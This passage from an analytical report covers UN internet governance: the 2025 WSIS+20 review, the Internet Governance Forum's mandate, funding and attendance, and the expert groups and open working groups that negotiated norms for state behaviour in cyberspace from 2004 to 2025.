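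Every government agreed to the fund, but they gave it hardly any money. Welcoming it in Tunis did not commit them to pay, because the text described it as voluntary and said it would only complement existing sources of finance.

### The 2025 review

Twenty years after Tunis, money and the role of governments were again the hardest subjects. Wolfgang Kleinwächter, a retired professor and former ICANN board member, gives the fullest account of the talks in CircleID's *WSIS+20*. The Albanian and Kenyan ambassadors consulted widely from June 2025 and published several drafts. Governments began the final negotiation on 9 December, and two days later most of the 127 paragraphs were in dispute. The ambassadors then circulated a new draft under a "silence procedure", which treats a text as agreed unless someone objects by a deadline. Governments challenged 55 paragraphs, and the United States said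 it could not support the document.

The US government also signalled that it would probably call a vote. A group of leading American technology organisations wrote to the State Department urging it to keep supporting the IGF and the multistakeholder approach. The president of the General Assembly produced a final compromise overnight, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote on 17 December. The timing suggests that the letter helped, but Kleinwächter does not show that it changed the decision.

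The G77, a bloc of developing countries that negotiates together, wanted a new financing mechanism. The United States opposed one, and the European Union preferred to make better use of existing institutions, according to Global Partners Digital's *WSIS+20* (2025). The negotiators settled on giving the question to a task force, as the Geneva summit had done. The new task force is internal, led by ITU and working "within existing resources", and is to recommend improvements in 2027.

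The statements that followed show how little the consensus covered. Digital Watch's transcript, *Afternoon session* (2025), records that the G77 and China regretted the omission of "common but differentiated responsibilities", the principle that richer countries should carry heavier obligations. India called the omission a dangerous precedent and complained that the text put off its promises on finance to future assessments. The United States objected to any standard that would legitimise international governance of the internet, and opposed references to the Global Digital Compact and the UN's new scientific panel on AI. It also dismissed a planned AI fellowship for government officials as more bureaucracy.

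Governments split along other lines over human rights. Russia said it would not be bound by three paragraphs, including two on the media and false information. Saudi Arabia and Iran rejected passages on gender-based violence and reproductive health. Argentina distanced itself from the gender language and from wording on disinformation, Israel from a reference to foreign occupation, and Ukraine from a paragraph against unilateral sanctions. Iran also refused to commit to the paragraph against internet shutdowns and complained that enhanced cooperation remained undefined and unimplemented.

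Kleinwächter thinks the document's low ambitions were probably a strength, because they kept a twenty-year process alive in a bad political climate. That is a reasonable defence of the process, but his claim that the multistakeholder approach has grown stronger is less convincing. He cites the text's 51 references to stakeholders, against 22 in the Tunis Agenda. Yet by his own account, governments shut everyone else out of the final negotiations, including the advisory board set up to link the two sides.

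The Assembly will hold its next full review in 2035. By 2027, the UN agencies responsible for the action lines have to draw up plans for each line, with possible targets and indicators. If those plans contain figures and dates that ministers know about, the 2035 reviewers will be able to check progress against them, which nobody did before 2010.

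## The Internet Governance Forum since 2006

The Tunis summit created one institution that still meets every year, the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), but governments gave it almost no power. In paragraph 72 of the Tunis Agenda, they asked the UN Secretary-General to convene a forum where governments, companies, engineers and civil society could discuss internet policy, exchange good practice and help developing countries take part. In later paragraphs, they ruled out oversight, binding results and any part in running the network. According to the IGF, the Secretary-General announced the forum in July 2006, and it first met in Athens from 30 October to 2 November.

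Paragraph 72 allows the IGF to discuss issues and, "where appropriate, make recommendations", although diplomats often describe it as a body that may discuss but not decide. The forum has made almost no recommendations. They need agreed wording, and the IGF has no members, votes or procedure for adopting a text. The lack of formal recommendations is therefore partly a choice by the people who run the forum, and governments did not impose it.

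### Programme, output and money

The Secretary-General appoints a Multistakeholder Advisory Group, which had 40 members in 2025, to plan the programme. Anyone may propose a session, and anyone who registers may attend online or in person. The 2025 meeting in Lillestrøm, Norway, had 262 sessions, according to the IGF Secretariat's *IGF 2025 Progress Report* (2026). Members of the IGF community ran 52 of them as workshops, and governments and international organisations ran 54 as "open forums".

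No one negotiates the forum's results. Organisers report on their sessions, the secretariat condenses the reports into "messages", and participants can comment on a draft before the final version appears. Governments don't have to approve the messages, so they aren't obliged to act on them.

Much of the work happens between meetings. In 2025, volunteers ran 32 "dynamic coalitions" on subjects such as children's rights online and network neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. The advisory group picks a few policy networks and best practice forums, which consult widely and publish reports. CADE, a civil society project on digital governance, reports in *IGF MAG approves four Policy Networks for 2026* (2026) that the group approved four networks for 2026 after reviewing more than 60 proposals.

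The secretariat depends on voluntary contributions to a UN trust fund, while the host country pays for the meeting. According to the IGF's *Interim Statement of Income and Expenditure* (2026), donors gave $2.4 million in 2025 and the fund spent $1.9 million, including $1.2 million on staff. It ended the year with $3.2 million available, enough for about 20 months at that rate. Yet the secretariat reported that it had resources for only four policy networks and best practice forums in 2025, although the community wanted more. Donors can stop giving at any time, so a secretariat in this position has good reason to keep a reserve instead of hiring.

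### Why governments accepted these terms

The terms suited governments that agreed on little else. The forum could not change American control over the domain name system, but critics of that control could raise it at a UN meeting, since paragraph 72 lists "critical Internet resources" among the subjects for discussion. Companies and civil society groups could take part as equals, which the summit had not allowed. Governments did not have to contribute money, and the forum was temporary, with a review by governments due within five years, so even a government that distrusted it risked little by agreeing.

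The objectors gained less than they may have hoped. The main themes in Athens were openness, security, diversity and access, and the organisers did not add critical internet resources until the 2007 meeting in Rio de Janeiro. From then on, governments could at least criticise American control in front of American officials.

### From trial to permanence

At the forum's first review, during the 2009 meeting in Sharm el-Sheikh, China opposed extending the mandate without reform, complaining that the forum could not deal with American control of key resources. The General Assembly extended the mandate anyway, for five years in 2010 and for ten more in 2015. In 2012, a working group of the UN's Commission on Science and Technology for Development called for more tangible results, better working methods, steadier funding, wider participation and closer links to other bodies.

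The secretariat was still working on those proposals in 2025. Most of them reappear in resolution 80/173, in which the UN General Assembly made the forum permanent that December. In paragraphs 96 to 103, the Assembly requested broader participation, more substantive outcomes and a yearly progress report. Governments also called on UN agencies to take the forum's outcomes into account in their own work, but went no further toward giving its messages weight.

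In *WSIS+20 Reaffirms Multistakeholder Governance and a Lasting IGF*, Rosas (2025) welcomed the chance to plan for the long term, writing on behalf of the Internet Society, a non-profit organisation that supports the forum. The renewals had taken a good deal of effort. In 2025 the Secretary-General filled the advisory group entirely with veterans of the forum and of the working group that preceded it, partly to steer the forum through the review. But the expiry dates also gave dissatisfied governments a regular chance to demand reform, which they have now given up.

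Making the forum permanent did not secure its funding. In paragraph 99 governments promised "appropriate staffing and resources" but named no sum, and in paragraph 103 they invited the Secretary-General to propose sustainable funding during the Assembly session that ended in September 2026. The UN's economic and social department, DESA, which hosts the secretariat, convened an expert group that April. According to UN DESA's *Internet Governance Forum Expert Group Meeting* (2026), the experts expected the regular UN budget to cover only part of the costs, leaving donors to pay for most of the staff, premises and activities. Even partial support will be hard to get, because the regular budget for 2026 is $270 million below that of 2025, with almost 19 per cent fewer posts, according to *UN's USD 3.45 Billion Budget for 2026 Reflects Deep Cuts* from IISD, a research institute that follows UN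 negotiations.

The forum also needs a new host every year. The secretariat told advisers in April 2026 that it still had trouble securing host countries, according to the IGF's *MAG Working Group on Strategy (WG-Strategy) Online Meeting* (2026). The expert group suggested using the UN's regional headquarters when no country volunteers.

Governments also called on the IGF to establish "a dialogue among Governments with the participation of all stakeholders". According to Afnic, which runs France's .fr domain, negotiators heavily debated participation and working methods, and this wording was the compromise. It could describe either a meeting where ministers talk and others watch or an ordinary session with more ministers. The expert group preferred the second reading and advised adapting the existing high-level sessions instead of adding a new track. The IGF (2026) reported that the advisory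 group backed a "Government Dialogue" in June 2026, but that its members still wanted its objectives defined. The promise of "enhanced cooperation" made in Tunis was similarly vague, although this time there is at least a body to carry it out.

### Who attends

The secretariat publishes the forum's attendance figures, which appear to be based on what people enter when they register. More than 11,000 people registered for Lillestrøm, and more than 9,400 took part: 3,435 collected a badge at the venue and over 6,000 joined online. The table gives percentages of participants, leaving out intergovernmental organisations and the press. "Host's region" means the host country's UN regional group.

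| Meeting | Civil society | Government | Private sector | Technical community | Host's region | Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, Poland | 35 | 19 | 25 | 12 | 32 | 19 |
| 2022, Ethiopia | 32 | 29 | 16 | 11 | 44 | 44 |
| 2023, Japan | 24 | 16 | 37 | 14 | 57 | 8 |
| 2024, Saudi Arabia | 11 | 48 | 25 | 7 | 49 | 11 |
| 2025, Norway | 34 | 35 | 14 | 10 | 63 | 10 |

The host country largely determines who comes. The host's region supplied the largest group of participants at all five meetings. Africa's share was 44 per cent in Addis Ababa and has been between 8 and 11 per cent since. The mix of professions changes as sharply, with civil society rising from 11 per cent of participants in Riyadh to 34 per cent in Lillestrøm six months later. More than 70 per cent of participants in Lillestrøm came from countries that the UN classes as very highly developed. More than a third were attending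 for the first time, most of them from Norway and its region.

Judging by these figures, the forum looks more like a series of regional conferences with an international core than a truly global forum, which would have a steadier audience. Online access has not evened out attendance. The figures also count keynote speakers and silent online viewers alike, so the expert group suggested tracking who gets to speak.

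### What the forum changed

Most assessments of the IGF come from people who run it or attend it. The secretariat prepared a paper on the forum's achievements from 2005 to 2025, with case studies, as evidence for the review that would decide the forum's future. The case studies may be accurate, but they can't be treated as a representative sample. In 2026, after twenty meetings of the forum, the expert group was still asking for clear indicators of its effectiveness.

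The evidence is strongest for the national, regional and youth forums. The secretariat recognised 177 of them in 2025. They exist in most UN member states and are easy to trace to the IGF because they use its name and have to follow its main principles. In 2025 the secretariat gave grants to about a dozen of them, with a limit of $5,000 for a national forum. The others found money elsewhere, which suggests that people in those countries want them. There is less evidence that they change policy. At the West African forum in 2025, parliamentarians adopted a declaration with legislative proposals, and the test will be whether any parliament passes them.

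The evidence that the IGF helped create internet exchange points is weaker. At an exchange point, networks in the same country pass traffic directly to each other, so an email between two offices in Nairobi need not travel through Europe. IGF workshops promoted the idea for years, and a best practice forum published guidance on it in 2015. But Kenyan providers opened their exchange in 2000, six years before the IGF first met, and the African Union and the Internet Society later ran a programme that trained people to build exchanges across Africa. The IGF probably helped to spread advice and introduce people to one another. It is hard to claim more without an example of an exchange whose founders learned how to build it at an IGF.

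The forum has attendance figures for its training but little evidence of results. In 2025 the secretariat paid for 202 people from developing countries to attend the global forum or a regional one, and ran close to thirty workshops with an average of about 80 participants. More than 300 parliamentarians took part in its activities. Little is known about what these people did afterwards, and the expert group recommended better follow-up, including of travel fellows. Training could be the forum's largest effect if even a small share of them went on to write national rules, but nobody has the data to show it.

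Network neutrality is the clearest case of an IGF idea moving to a body with power. In 2013 the IGF's dynamic coalition on the subject drafted a model rule. Luca Belli, a researcher who helped to found the coalition, then put the draft before the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with its own treaties and court. Its member governments adopted a recommendation on network neutrality in January 2016. Most claims about the IGF lack this kind of link, in which a named person took a specific text from the forum to an institution that governments take seriously. The coalition deserves credit for part of the drafting but not for the idea, since Chile had passed a network neutrality law in 2010. The Council's recommendation does not bind its members.

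### Talk without a text

Critics who call the IGF a talking shop that ministers and large companies ignore are only partly right about attendance. More than forty ministers, deputy ministers and digital ambassadors took part in the high-level sessions in Lillestrøm, and Google, Meta and TikTok sent senior representatives. But the secretariat counts the three groups of officials together, so the number of ministers was smaller. Business supplied only 14 per cent of participants, down from 37 per cent in Japan two years earlier, and the figures do not show whether companies send people who can change company policy. The Secretary-General created a 15-member Leadership Panel in 2022 to raise the forum's profile, and the expert group now wants a review of how actively its members take part.

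Some insiders also complain about the lack of results. When advisers discussed reform in February 2026, one said that working group reports should have tangible consequences (IGF, 2026). Another worried that the next advisory group would be too busy organising a conference to think about strategy. The advisers had three overlapping sets of reform proposals to merge.

Defenders reply that people speak more freely when nobody has to agree on a text. A diplomat in a negotiation usually has instructions and guards each phrase because it may reappear in the next document. In a discussion, the same diplomat can explore an idea, concede a point or admit not knowing something. In CircleID's *Shaping the Future of the IGF*, Concettina Cassa, an Italian official, and Anriette Esterhuysen, a former chair of the advisory group, call for timelier and more effective outputs but would keep the forum non-negotiating.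 The expert group would also keep it that way. The Association for Progressive Communications (APC 2026), a network of civil society groups, calls the IGF one of the few places where people of different views can openly discuss internet shutdowns, censorship and the lack of corporate accountability.

Network neutrality was discussed both at the IGF and at a meeting that produced an agreed text. In April 2014 Brazil hosted NETmundial in São Paulo, where governments, companies, engineers and civil society drafted a statement on internet governance in two days. They could not agree on network neutrality and listed it among the points for further discussion. The IGF coalition was able to write its model rule the year before because nobody outside the coalition had to accept it. This supports the defenders' case, at least for specific and contested ideas.

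NETmundial also weakens their case, because it shows that an open meeting can agree on a text. Its participants produced principles, though Russia, India and Cuba did not endorse them. In its 2025 review, the General Assembly took note of the guidelines from NETmundial's 2024 successor. NETmundial had one subject, a determined host and a drafting committee, while the IGF has hundreds of sessions and a different host each year. The IGF could use NETmundial's method for a single question without turning the whole meeting into a negotiation, and paragraph 72 would allow it.

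Participants in the Forum cannot always speak freely, even though it does not negotiate texts. At the 2009 meeting, UN security staff took down a poster for a book on internet censorship that mentioned China's "Great Firewall". The UN was reluctant to offend a member state on UN premises.

The 2022 meeting in Addis Ababa was a harder test. A civil war had left Ethiopia's Tigray region without internet service for about two years. Prime Minister Abiy Ahmed told the opening session that the internet had helped to spread disinformation during the conflict, and one of his ministers said there was no timetable for restoring service. Participants could question the shutdown in the country that imposed it, and the government had to defend itself in public. That is a benefit, because a government's excuses can be evidence that a norm exists. But service began to return because of a peace agreement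 signed before the forum opened.

The IGF is therefore good at letting people develop proposals that others are not ready to accept, and at making some governments explain themselves. It has little influence over a government that is willing to explain itself and carry on. Critics who want the forum to make decisions are asking for something the 2005 bargain excluded, but their complaint about follow-up is fair, because the forum could track what happens to its proposals without negotiating anything.

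### Nairobi, December 2026

The first meeting of the permanent forum is due in Nairobi from 14 to 18 December 2026, online and at the Kenyatta International Convention Centre. Its theme is "Governing the Internet in the Age of Intelligence: Our Shared Responsibility", and APC reports that the IGF expects over 9,000 participants from more than 165 countries. The IGF (2026) schedule, published on 5 December, lists 359 sessions in 14 rooms, over a third more than in Lillestrøm. In April, the head of the secretariat urged advisers to consolidate existing workstreams instead of adding more. They kept the policy networks to four, but the meeting has grown, and a participant can attend only a small fraction of the sessions.

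The organisers plan to try a new format, the "policy lab", a small session on an emerging problem that should end with a short paper and practical options for follow-up. The expert group proposed a one-year trial with monitoring. If the organisers publish what the labs recommended and who adopted it, the forum will have its first regular record of whether others use its ideas.

Africa's share of participants should rise well above 2025's 10 per cent at the Nairobi meeting, since every recent host has drawn heavily on its own region. The following meeting, held elsewhere, will be more informative because it will show whether that share holds.

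The Government Dialogue will show whether officials speak differently when they have no text to defend. Internet shutdowns, which the 2025 resolution discourages, would be a good subject for it. On 25 June 2024, as protesters against a tax bill broke into Kenya's parliament, internet traffic in the country fell sharply. Operators blamed undersea cables, while rights groups suspected a deliberate shutdown. Delegates in Nairobi can ask Kenyan officials about that day without having to agree on an answer.

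## The closed expert groups on state behaviour in cyberspace, 2004 to 2021

In the Groups of Governmental Experts (GGEs) on cyber security, a few officials met in private to agree on a text, and any one of them could block it. The Internet Governance Forum, by contrast, draws thousands of people who don't have to agree on anything. Four of the six GGEs produced a report, and those reports contain most of what UN members have since accepted about how states should behave online.

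### Six groups, four reports

| Group | States | Sessions | Chair | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004–2005 | 15 | 3 | Andrey Krutskikh, Russia | No report |
| 2009–2010 | 15 | 4 | Andrey Krutskikh, Russia | Report calling for talks on norms |
| 2012–2013 | 15 | 3 | Deborah Stokes, Australia | Report accepting that international law applies |
| 2014–2015 | 20 | 4 | Carlos Perez, Brazil | Report with eleven voluntary norms |
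| 2016–2017 | 25 | 4 | Karsten Geier, Germany | No report |
| 2019–2021 | 25 | 4 | Guilherme Patriota, Brazil | Report with guidance on the eleven norms |

Dominioni and Persi Paoli (2026), in *Unpacking United Nations OEWG on ICT*, count four agreed reports from six groups, and the groups' own records confirm this. The earliest record is the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Developments in the Field of Information* (2005). The UN reused that title for the 2010, 2013 and 2015 reports and the 2017 record, then published the 2021 report as *Group of Governmental Experts on Advancing Responsible State Behaviour in Cyberspace* (2021).

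The UN issued a document for each of the six groups, but only four groups reached consensus. The documents for the other two contain little more than the mandate, the dates, the members' names and a sentence recording that the group reached no consensus. A UNODA fact sheet lists four sessions each for the 2005 and 2013 groups, but the groups' own records show three.

Each group met formally for three to four weeks in total, spread over eight to eighteen months. According to the membership lists, 44 states served on at least one group. Only China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States served on all six, so every group included the five permanent members of the Security Council.

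### From no report to "international law applies"

The UN's record gives only "the complexity of the issues involved" as the reason for the 2005 failure. Digital Watch's *UN Group of Governmental Experts* attributes it mainly to disagreement over how the new technology affected national security and military affairs. Members had held very different positions from the start. According to Tikk and Kerttunen (2023), in *International Cybersecurity*, Russia argued in 1998 that digital technology, and information itself, were weapons that required a treaty. The United States did not want one, and in December 2005 it cast the only vote against the Assembly resolution that provided for another group.

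By 2010 the United States had changed course under President Obama. Large cyber attacks on Estonia in 2007 had made the subject harder to dismiss, and Estonia had joined the group. Its members noted growing reports that states were developing digital tools for war and espionage. They warned that states could misread one another because it was hard to tell who was behind an attack and states had no shared idea of acceptable behaviour. Their five recommendations covered dialogue on norms, confidence-building, exchanges of information, help for poorer countries and common definitions. The members did not recommend that states refrain from anything, which probably explains why they could agree.

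The 2013 group accepted, in a single sentence, that international law, and the UN Charter in particular, applies to cyberspace. If existing law already covers cyber attacks, no government can claim to be acting where no law applies, and the case for a new treaty is weaker.

Russia and China, which had circulated a draft code of conduct in 2011, were giving ground here, but they gained from the next paragraph of the group's report. It affirmed that state sovereignty covers digital infrastructure on a country's territory, which suits a government that wants control over its own network. A paragraph on human rights followed, which suited the Western members. The group "noted" the draft code in one sentence, and the groups of 2015 and 2021 did the same with a revised version.

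The 2013 group left the question of how international law applies for further study.

### The eleven norms

The 2015 group had 20 members and a broader mandate that included the use of digital technology in conflicts. It agreed on eleven voluntary, non-binding norms, labelled (a) to (k).

| Norm | What states should do |
|---|---|
| (a) | Work together to make networks more stable and secure, and to prevent harmful practices |
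| (b) | After an incident, weigh all the evidence, including the context and the difficulty of proving who did it |
| (c) | Not knowingly let anyone use their territory for internationally wrongful acts online |
| (d) | Consider how best to share information and to prosecute terrorists and criminals who use the technology |
| (e) | Respect human rights online, including privacy and free expression |
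| (f) | Not damage or disrupt critical infrastructure, such as power or water systems, in breach of international law |
| (g) | Protect their own critical infrastructure |
| (h) | Help other states whose critical infrastructure is under attack, if asked, and act on requests to stop attacks coming from their own territory |
| (i) | Keep the supply chain for digital products secure, and try to stop the spread of malicious tools and hidden functions |
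| (j) | Encourage people to report security flaws, and share the fixes |
| (k) | Not attack another country's cyber emergency response teams, or use their own teams to attack others |

Norms (f) and (k) forbid governments to carry out particular kinds of attack, and norm (c) limits what they may tolerate from others. The other eight are mostly requests for states to cooperate or look after their own networks, with wording such as "consider", "encourage" and "take reasonable steps". Norm (k) comes closest to meeting Jurkovich's test for a norm, because it specifies the actor and the act and has no exceptions. It is harder to judge whether a state has breached norm (f), because an observer must first decide whether the attack broke international law.

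### Why states with offensive programmes agreed

The 2015 group included the United States, Russia, China, Israel and the United Kingdom, which all had serious offensive cyber capabilities. In April 2015, between the group's last two sessions, the US Department of Defense said in a new published strategy that its forces should be able to disrupt an enemy's command networks and military-related critical infrastructure. Two months later the American expert accepted a norm against attacking critical infrastructure.

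The two positions were compatible because the norm, as the group had worded it, required states with offensive programmes to give up little that they thought they were entitled to do. Norm (f) covers only activity "contrary to its obligations under international law". In war, a power station that supplies an army can be a lawful target, and the norm does not prohibit attacking it then. The group also stated that the norms do not limit any action that international law otherwise permits. Norm (f) applies to damage and disruption, so it does not clearly cover spying, or hacking into a power grid and waiting there in case of a future war.

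The remaining norms were in the participating countries' interest. Wealthy countries depend heavily on computer networks and had much to lose from attacks on power grids and hospitals. Computer emergency response teams clean up after cyberattacks, so a government that disables another country's team risks losing that team's help when an attack spreads.

The report also contains something for each camp. Western governments got the norm on human rights and the two clearest prohibitions. Russia and China got strong wording on sovereignty and non-intervention, and a warning that an attack's apparent origin in a country may not be enough to blame its government. They also got a sentence that accusations against states should be substantiated, which helps governments that are often accused. Developing countries got an acknowledgement that they might need help before they could carry out the norms.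 This account of who wanted what is an inference from the text and the governments' known positions.

On the hardest legal questions, the group chose words that each side could read in its own way. Its report noted the "inherent right" of states to take measures recognised in the Charter. That phrase comes from Article 51, on self-defence, but the report did not use the word "self-defence". It also listed humanity, necessity, proportionality and distinction as established principles "where applicable", without naming the law of war, to which they belong. Negotiators in Tunis had used the same method for "enhanced cooperation".

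The bargain fits Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's argument that states tend to write agreements they can keep without changing their behaviour much. But the norms gave governments a common standard to cite against each other. In December 2015 the General Assembly unanimously called on all members to be guided by the report.

### The understanding between the United States and China

On 25 September 2015, three months after the group finished, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced a separate deal under which neither government would conduct or knowingly support online theft of trade secrets to benefit its own companies. In May 2014 American prosecutors had charged five Chinese military officers with hacking US companies, and China had responded by suspending a bilateral working group on cyber issues. In April 2015 Obama signed an order that allowed sanctions over such hacking, and shortly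 before Xi's visit to Washington that September, the American press reported that officials were preparing to use it.

None of the eleven norms mentions commercial theft. The presidential understanding was also more specific about what it forbade and, unlike the UN norms, was backed by a threat of sanctions. The understanding cannot explain why China accepted the norms, because the UN group had already agreed on its report on 26 June. Both agreements probably benefited because Beijing and Washington wanted the visit to go well.

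The UN group may have helped in a smaller way, by keeping officials from both countries meeting after China walked out of the bilateral talks. Its first session opened in July 2014, two months after the walkout, and the two presidents welcomed its report in September 2015. This does not show whether the theft then declined.

### The breakdown of 2017

The next group met from August 2016 to June 2017, in a worse political climate. In December 2016 the United States expelled 35 Russian officials over interference in its presidential election. Even so, the experts agreed on a good deal. According to the United Nations' *First Committee 19th meeting* (2017), Geier, the chair, later told the Assembly's disarmament committee that the results included procedures for one state to notify another of an attack, templates for judging how serious an incident was, and advice on carrying out the 2015 norms.

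The experts disagreed over how international law applies, particularly the right of self-defence, the law on countermeasures, and international humanitarian law (the law of war). The UN Charter recognises the right of self-defence when an "armed attack" occurs. Countermeasures are steps short of force that would normally be illegal, but that a state may take to make another state stop wronging it.

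Michele Markoff, the American expert, wanted clear statements on all three. In *Explanation of Position at the Conclusion of the 2016-2017 UN Group* (Markoff 2017), she argued that the law on how a victim may respond also limits the response, so spelling it out would deter attackers and reassure everyone else. She accused the members who refused of believing that their states could act in cyberspace without constraint. She thought a report without a clear position on these points would send a "potentially destabilizing signal", and she preferred to have no report.

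Cuba's expert, Miguel Rodríguez, thought the same statements would make conflict more likely. In his *Declaration by Miguel Rodríguez, Representative of Cuba, at the Final Session* (2017), he objected to paragraph 34 of the draft because it would legitimise sanctions and even military action by states "claiming to be victims". He denied that malicious use of digital technology could be equivalent to an armed attack. He also rejected the reference to humanitarian law, which he said would legitimise war in cyberspace. Cuba wanted negotiations on a binding treaty and a working group open to every state.

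The United States had the stronger argument on the law of war, because the Geneva Conventions regulate wars without approving of them, and Cuba is a party to them. Rodríguez's argument about self-defence was better. Earlier groups had acknowledged that it is often hard to establish who carried out a cyber attack, and few governments have the means to find out or to strike back. A text that affirmed the right of self-defence without defining an armed attack would have helped the strongest states most. However, leaving the right out of the text would not have abolished it, because the 2015 group had already noted that the Charter applies "in its entirety".

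Just Security's *International Cyber Law Politicized* (2017) blamed a few states, including Cuba and reportedly Russia and China, and called their rejection of the text "counter-productive and irresponsible". CCDCOE's *Back to Square One*, an analysis from a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre, also reports that China, Cuba and Russia signalled that it was too early to discuss the finer legal points. But by Markoff's account, the United States would not accept the final draft either. The group considered several drafts, one of them on its last day, so she and Rodríguez may have been objecting to different versions. No wording satisfied both the side that thought the text contained too much law and the side that thought it contained too little.

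Geier kept seeking agreement for weeks after the last session. He proposed an extra informal meeting and compromise terms, which the overwhelming majority of experts accepted, but not all. The group could adopt a report only as a whole and by consensus, so the practical advice that nobody opposed was lost along with the disputed paragraphs.

### The 2021 report

A new group reached consensus on 28 May 2021, although many observers had thought the format was finished. Henriksen (2019) had argued in *The End of the Road for the UN GGE Process* that the earlier dispute was as much about strategy, politics and ideology as about law, and that states could agree only on the most basic legal findings. Henriksen expected regional agreements among like-minded states to replace ambitious global efforts.

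Most of the 2021 report explains how to carry out the norms of 2015. Under norm (c), for example, a state that learns of an attack passing through its territory should take reasonable steps to stop it but is not expected to monitor all traffic. A government that receives a warning should acknowledge it, which does not mean accepting that the warning is correct. On norm (f), the group gave examples of critical infrastructure, including hospitals, energy, water, finance and elections, but left each state to decide what counts as critical in its own country. On norm (j), it suggested legal protection for researchers who look for security flaws. Much of this continues the practical work that the 2017 group had been unable to publish.

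The group's one legal advance was to name international humanitarian law and state that it applies only in armed conflict. The group added that recalling the principles "by no means legitimizes or encourages conflict", which answers Cuba's 2017 objection almost directly. It repeated the 2015 formula on self-defence nearly word for word and asked for more study. The report's section on international law does not mention countermeasures. Experts could set out their governments' legal views in detail in a separate compendium, which did not require anyone else's agreement.

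ICT4Peace's *Incremental Progress Or Circular Motion* (2021) asked whether such progress was more circular than linear. The criticism is fair on self-defence, because the group ended with the same position its predecessor had reached six years earlier. It is less fair on the norms, because the 2021 report gives officials much more guidance on putting norm (c) or (h) into practice than the 2015 report, which gives each norm a sentence or two.

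The United States rejected vague wording on self-defence in 2017 but accepted it in 2021. Henriksen was therefore wrong about the format but largely right about how much law states could agree on.

### Whether small closed groups bargain better

Small groups should find it easier to agree, partly because fewer members can block a text. If each member had a 2 per cent chance of blocking a text, independently of the others, a group of 15 would fail about 26 per cent of the time, a group of 25 about 40 per cent, and a group of all 193 UN members about 98 per cent. Privacy should also help, since an expert can suggest a concession without it being reported in the press. After the 2017 failure, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Year in Review* warned that an open group would make the discussion unwieldy.

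The record only weakly supports the idea that larger groups are less likely to reach consensus. Groups of 15 reached it in two of three attempts, the group of 20 in its only attempt, and groups of 25 in one of two. Six cases are too few to show an effect of size. Both of the later open working groups also adopted reports by consensus, although any UN member could block the result and independent vetoes would have made agreement least likely there. Vetoes are evidently not independent, because most governments do not block a text that the major powers and their own allies support.

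Personal trust does not explain the difference between success and failure either. Krutskikh and Markoff represented Russia and the United States in the groups of 2005, 2010, 2015 and 2017, and only two of those groups succeeded. Relations between the great powers do not fully explain the difference. On 15 April 2021, between the last two sessions of the final group, the United States imposed sanctions on Russia over the SolarWinds hack, in which Russian intelligence had broken into US government networks. Six weeks later both countries accepted the group's report.

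Which states were members may have mattered more than how many there were. Of the 25 states in the 2017 group, 17 returned for the successful 2021 group. Cuba served only on the 2017 group, and its absence in 2021 removed one likely objector. Russia and China, however, had reportedly shared its objections and were members both times. Cuba also went along with the consensus in the open working group that reported in March 2021, so its presence did not always prevent agreement.

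The content of the text explains more about whether a group reached agreement than its format or mandate does. The groups of 2010, 2013, 2015 and 2021 postponed disputed questions or addressed them in wording that both sides could accept. In 2017 the United States insisted on settling those questions and others refused. The 2015 group had the same format and a similar mandate on international law, but its members were willing not to mention self-defence by name.

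One clear point in favour of closed groups is that one of them produced all eleven norms, while the open groups have added none. But the closed groups of 2017 and 2021 added none either. By then states had probably agreed on most of the limits that required them to give up little, and the rest were hard to agree on in any format.

The closed format also left the 149 states that never had a seat without a vote on texts meant to guide their conduct. Geier wondered in October 2017 whether 25 members were too many for informal exchange and too few to represent the UN. The Cipher Brief reported that year that non-aligned states were becoming more vocal on the subject, and said Russia might propose a group open to everyone, which it did in 2018.

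## The open working groups and the permanent cyber body, 2019 to 2026

In 2018 Russia proposed a cyber group open to every member state, an idea with obvious appeal for governments that had never sat on an expert group. The United States and many of its allies opposed it, partly because Russia's resolution also listed rules taken from the expert groups' reports, and they thought the selection distorted the originals. They proposed a sixth expert group instead, which would consult other governments during its work.

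The Assembly approved both forums, with 119 votes for one and 138 for the other. Since it has 193 members, at least 64 states must have voted for both. The United States and Russia were fighting over the format, but a large part of the membership was content to have two forums.

### Two consensus reports in eleven weeks

The Open-Ended Working Group (OEWG) of 2019 to 2021 adopted its report by consensus on 12 March 2021, and the expert group did the same on 28 May. States in the OEWG mainly reaffirmed what the expert groups had already agreed, according to Digital Watch's *OEWG 2019-2021 final substantive report*. States added that the norms do not replace or alter their legal obligations. The chair, Swiss ambassador Jürg Lauber, put the disputed proposals into a summary issued on his own responsibility, so no government had to accept them. The 2017 expert group had not separated agreed and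 disputed points in this way.

Rivalry probably helped too. Russia had sponsored the open group and the United States the expert group, so each wanted its own to succeed. All 25 members of the expert group also sat in the open one, and a government that blocked one report could expect its rivals to block the other. This is an inference, since governments do not state such motives publicly.

Russia secured a successor to the open group before that group had finished. On 31 December 2020, the Assembly voted 92 to 50, with 21 abstentions, to create another OEWG for 2021 to 2025. Opponents objected to choosing a successor before the existing group had reported. France, Egypt and others were meanwhile promoting a permanent programme of action as their own successor, so the new group began work amid a dispute over what should replace it.

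### Progress reports in wartime

The 2021–2025 OEWG had held one full session when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. In May the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union blamed Russia for the hack of the Viasat satellite network that had cut off users in Ukraine as the invasion began. In July all three, along with Ukraine and Russia, let the group's first progress report pass by consensus. Under Burhan Gafoor, the Singaporean ambassador who chaired the group throughout, states agreed on two more progress reports and a final report. *Unpacking Open Ended Working Group on ICT Security* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, presents this record as proof that multilateral diplomacy can still succeed.

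| Report | Main result |
|---|---|
| July 2022 | Agreement to set up a directory of contact points |
| July 2023 | Rules for the directory, and some common ground on a permanent body |
| July 2024 | A detailed outline of the permanent body |
| July 2025 | The remaining rules for the permanent body, and a planned web portal for training and assistance |

The open working groups are a better test of whether a forum can keep rivals talking than anything in the expert groups' history, because the members were now on opposite sides of a large war. But most of their agreements concern procedures and institutions, many of which serve the talks themselves.

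The directory is the most practical result for governments outside the negotiations. Each participating government names diplomats and technical specialists whom other governments can contact, for example when an attack seems to come from its territory. The expert group of 2015 recommended a directory, and UNIDIR's *Confidence-Building Measures* (2026) follows the idea through the later negotiations. According to the United Nations record, the listed contacts first met on 9 May 2024, nine years after the recommendation.

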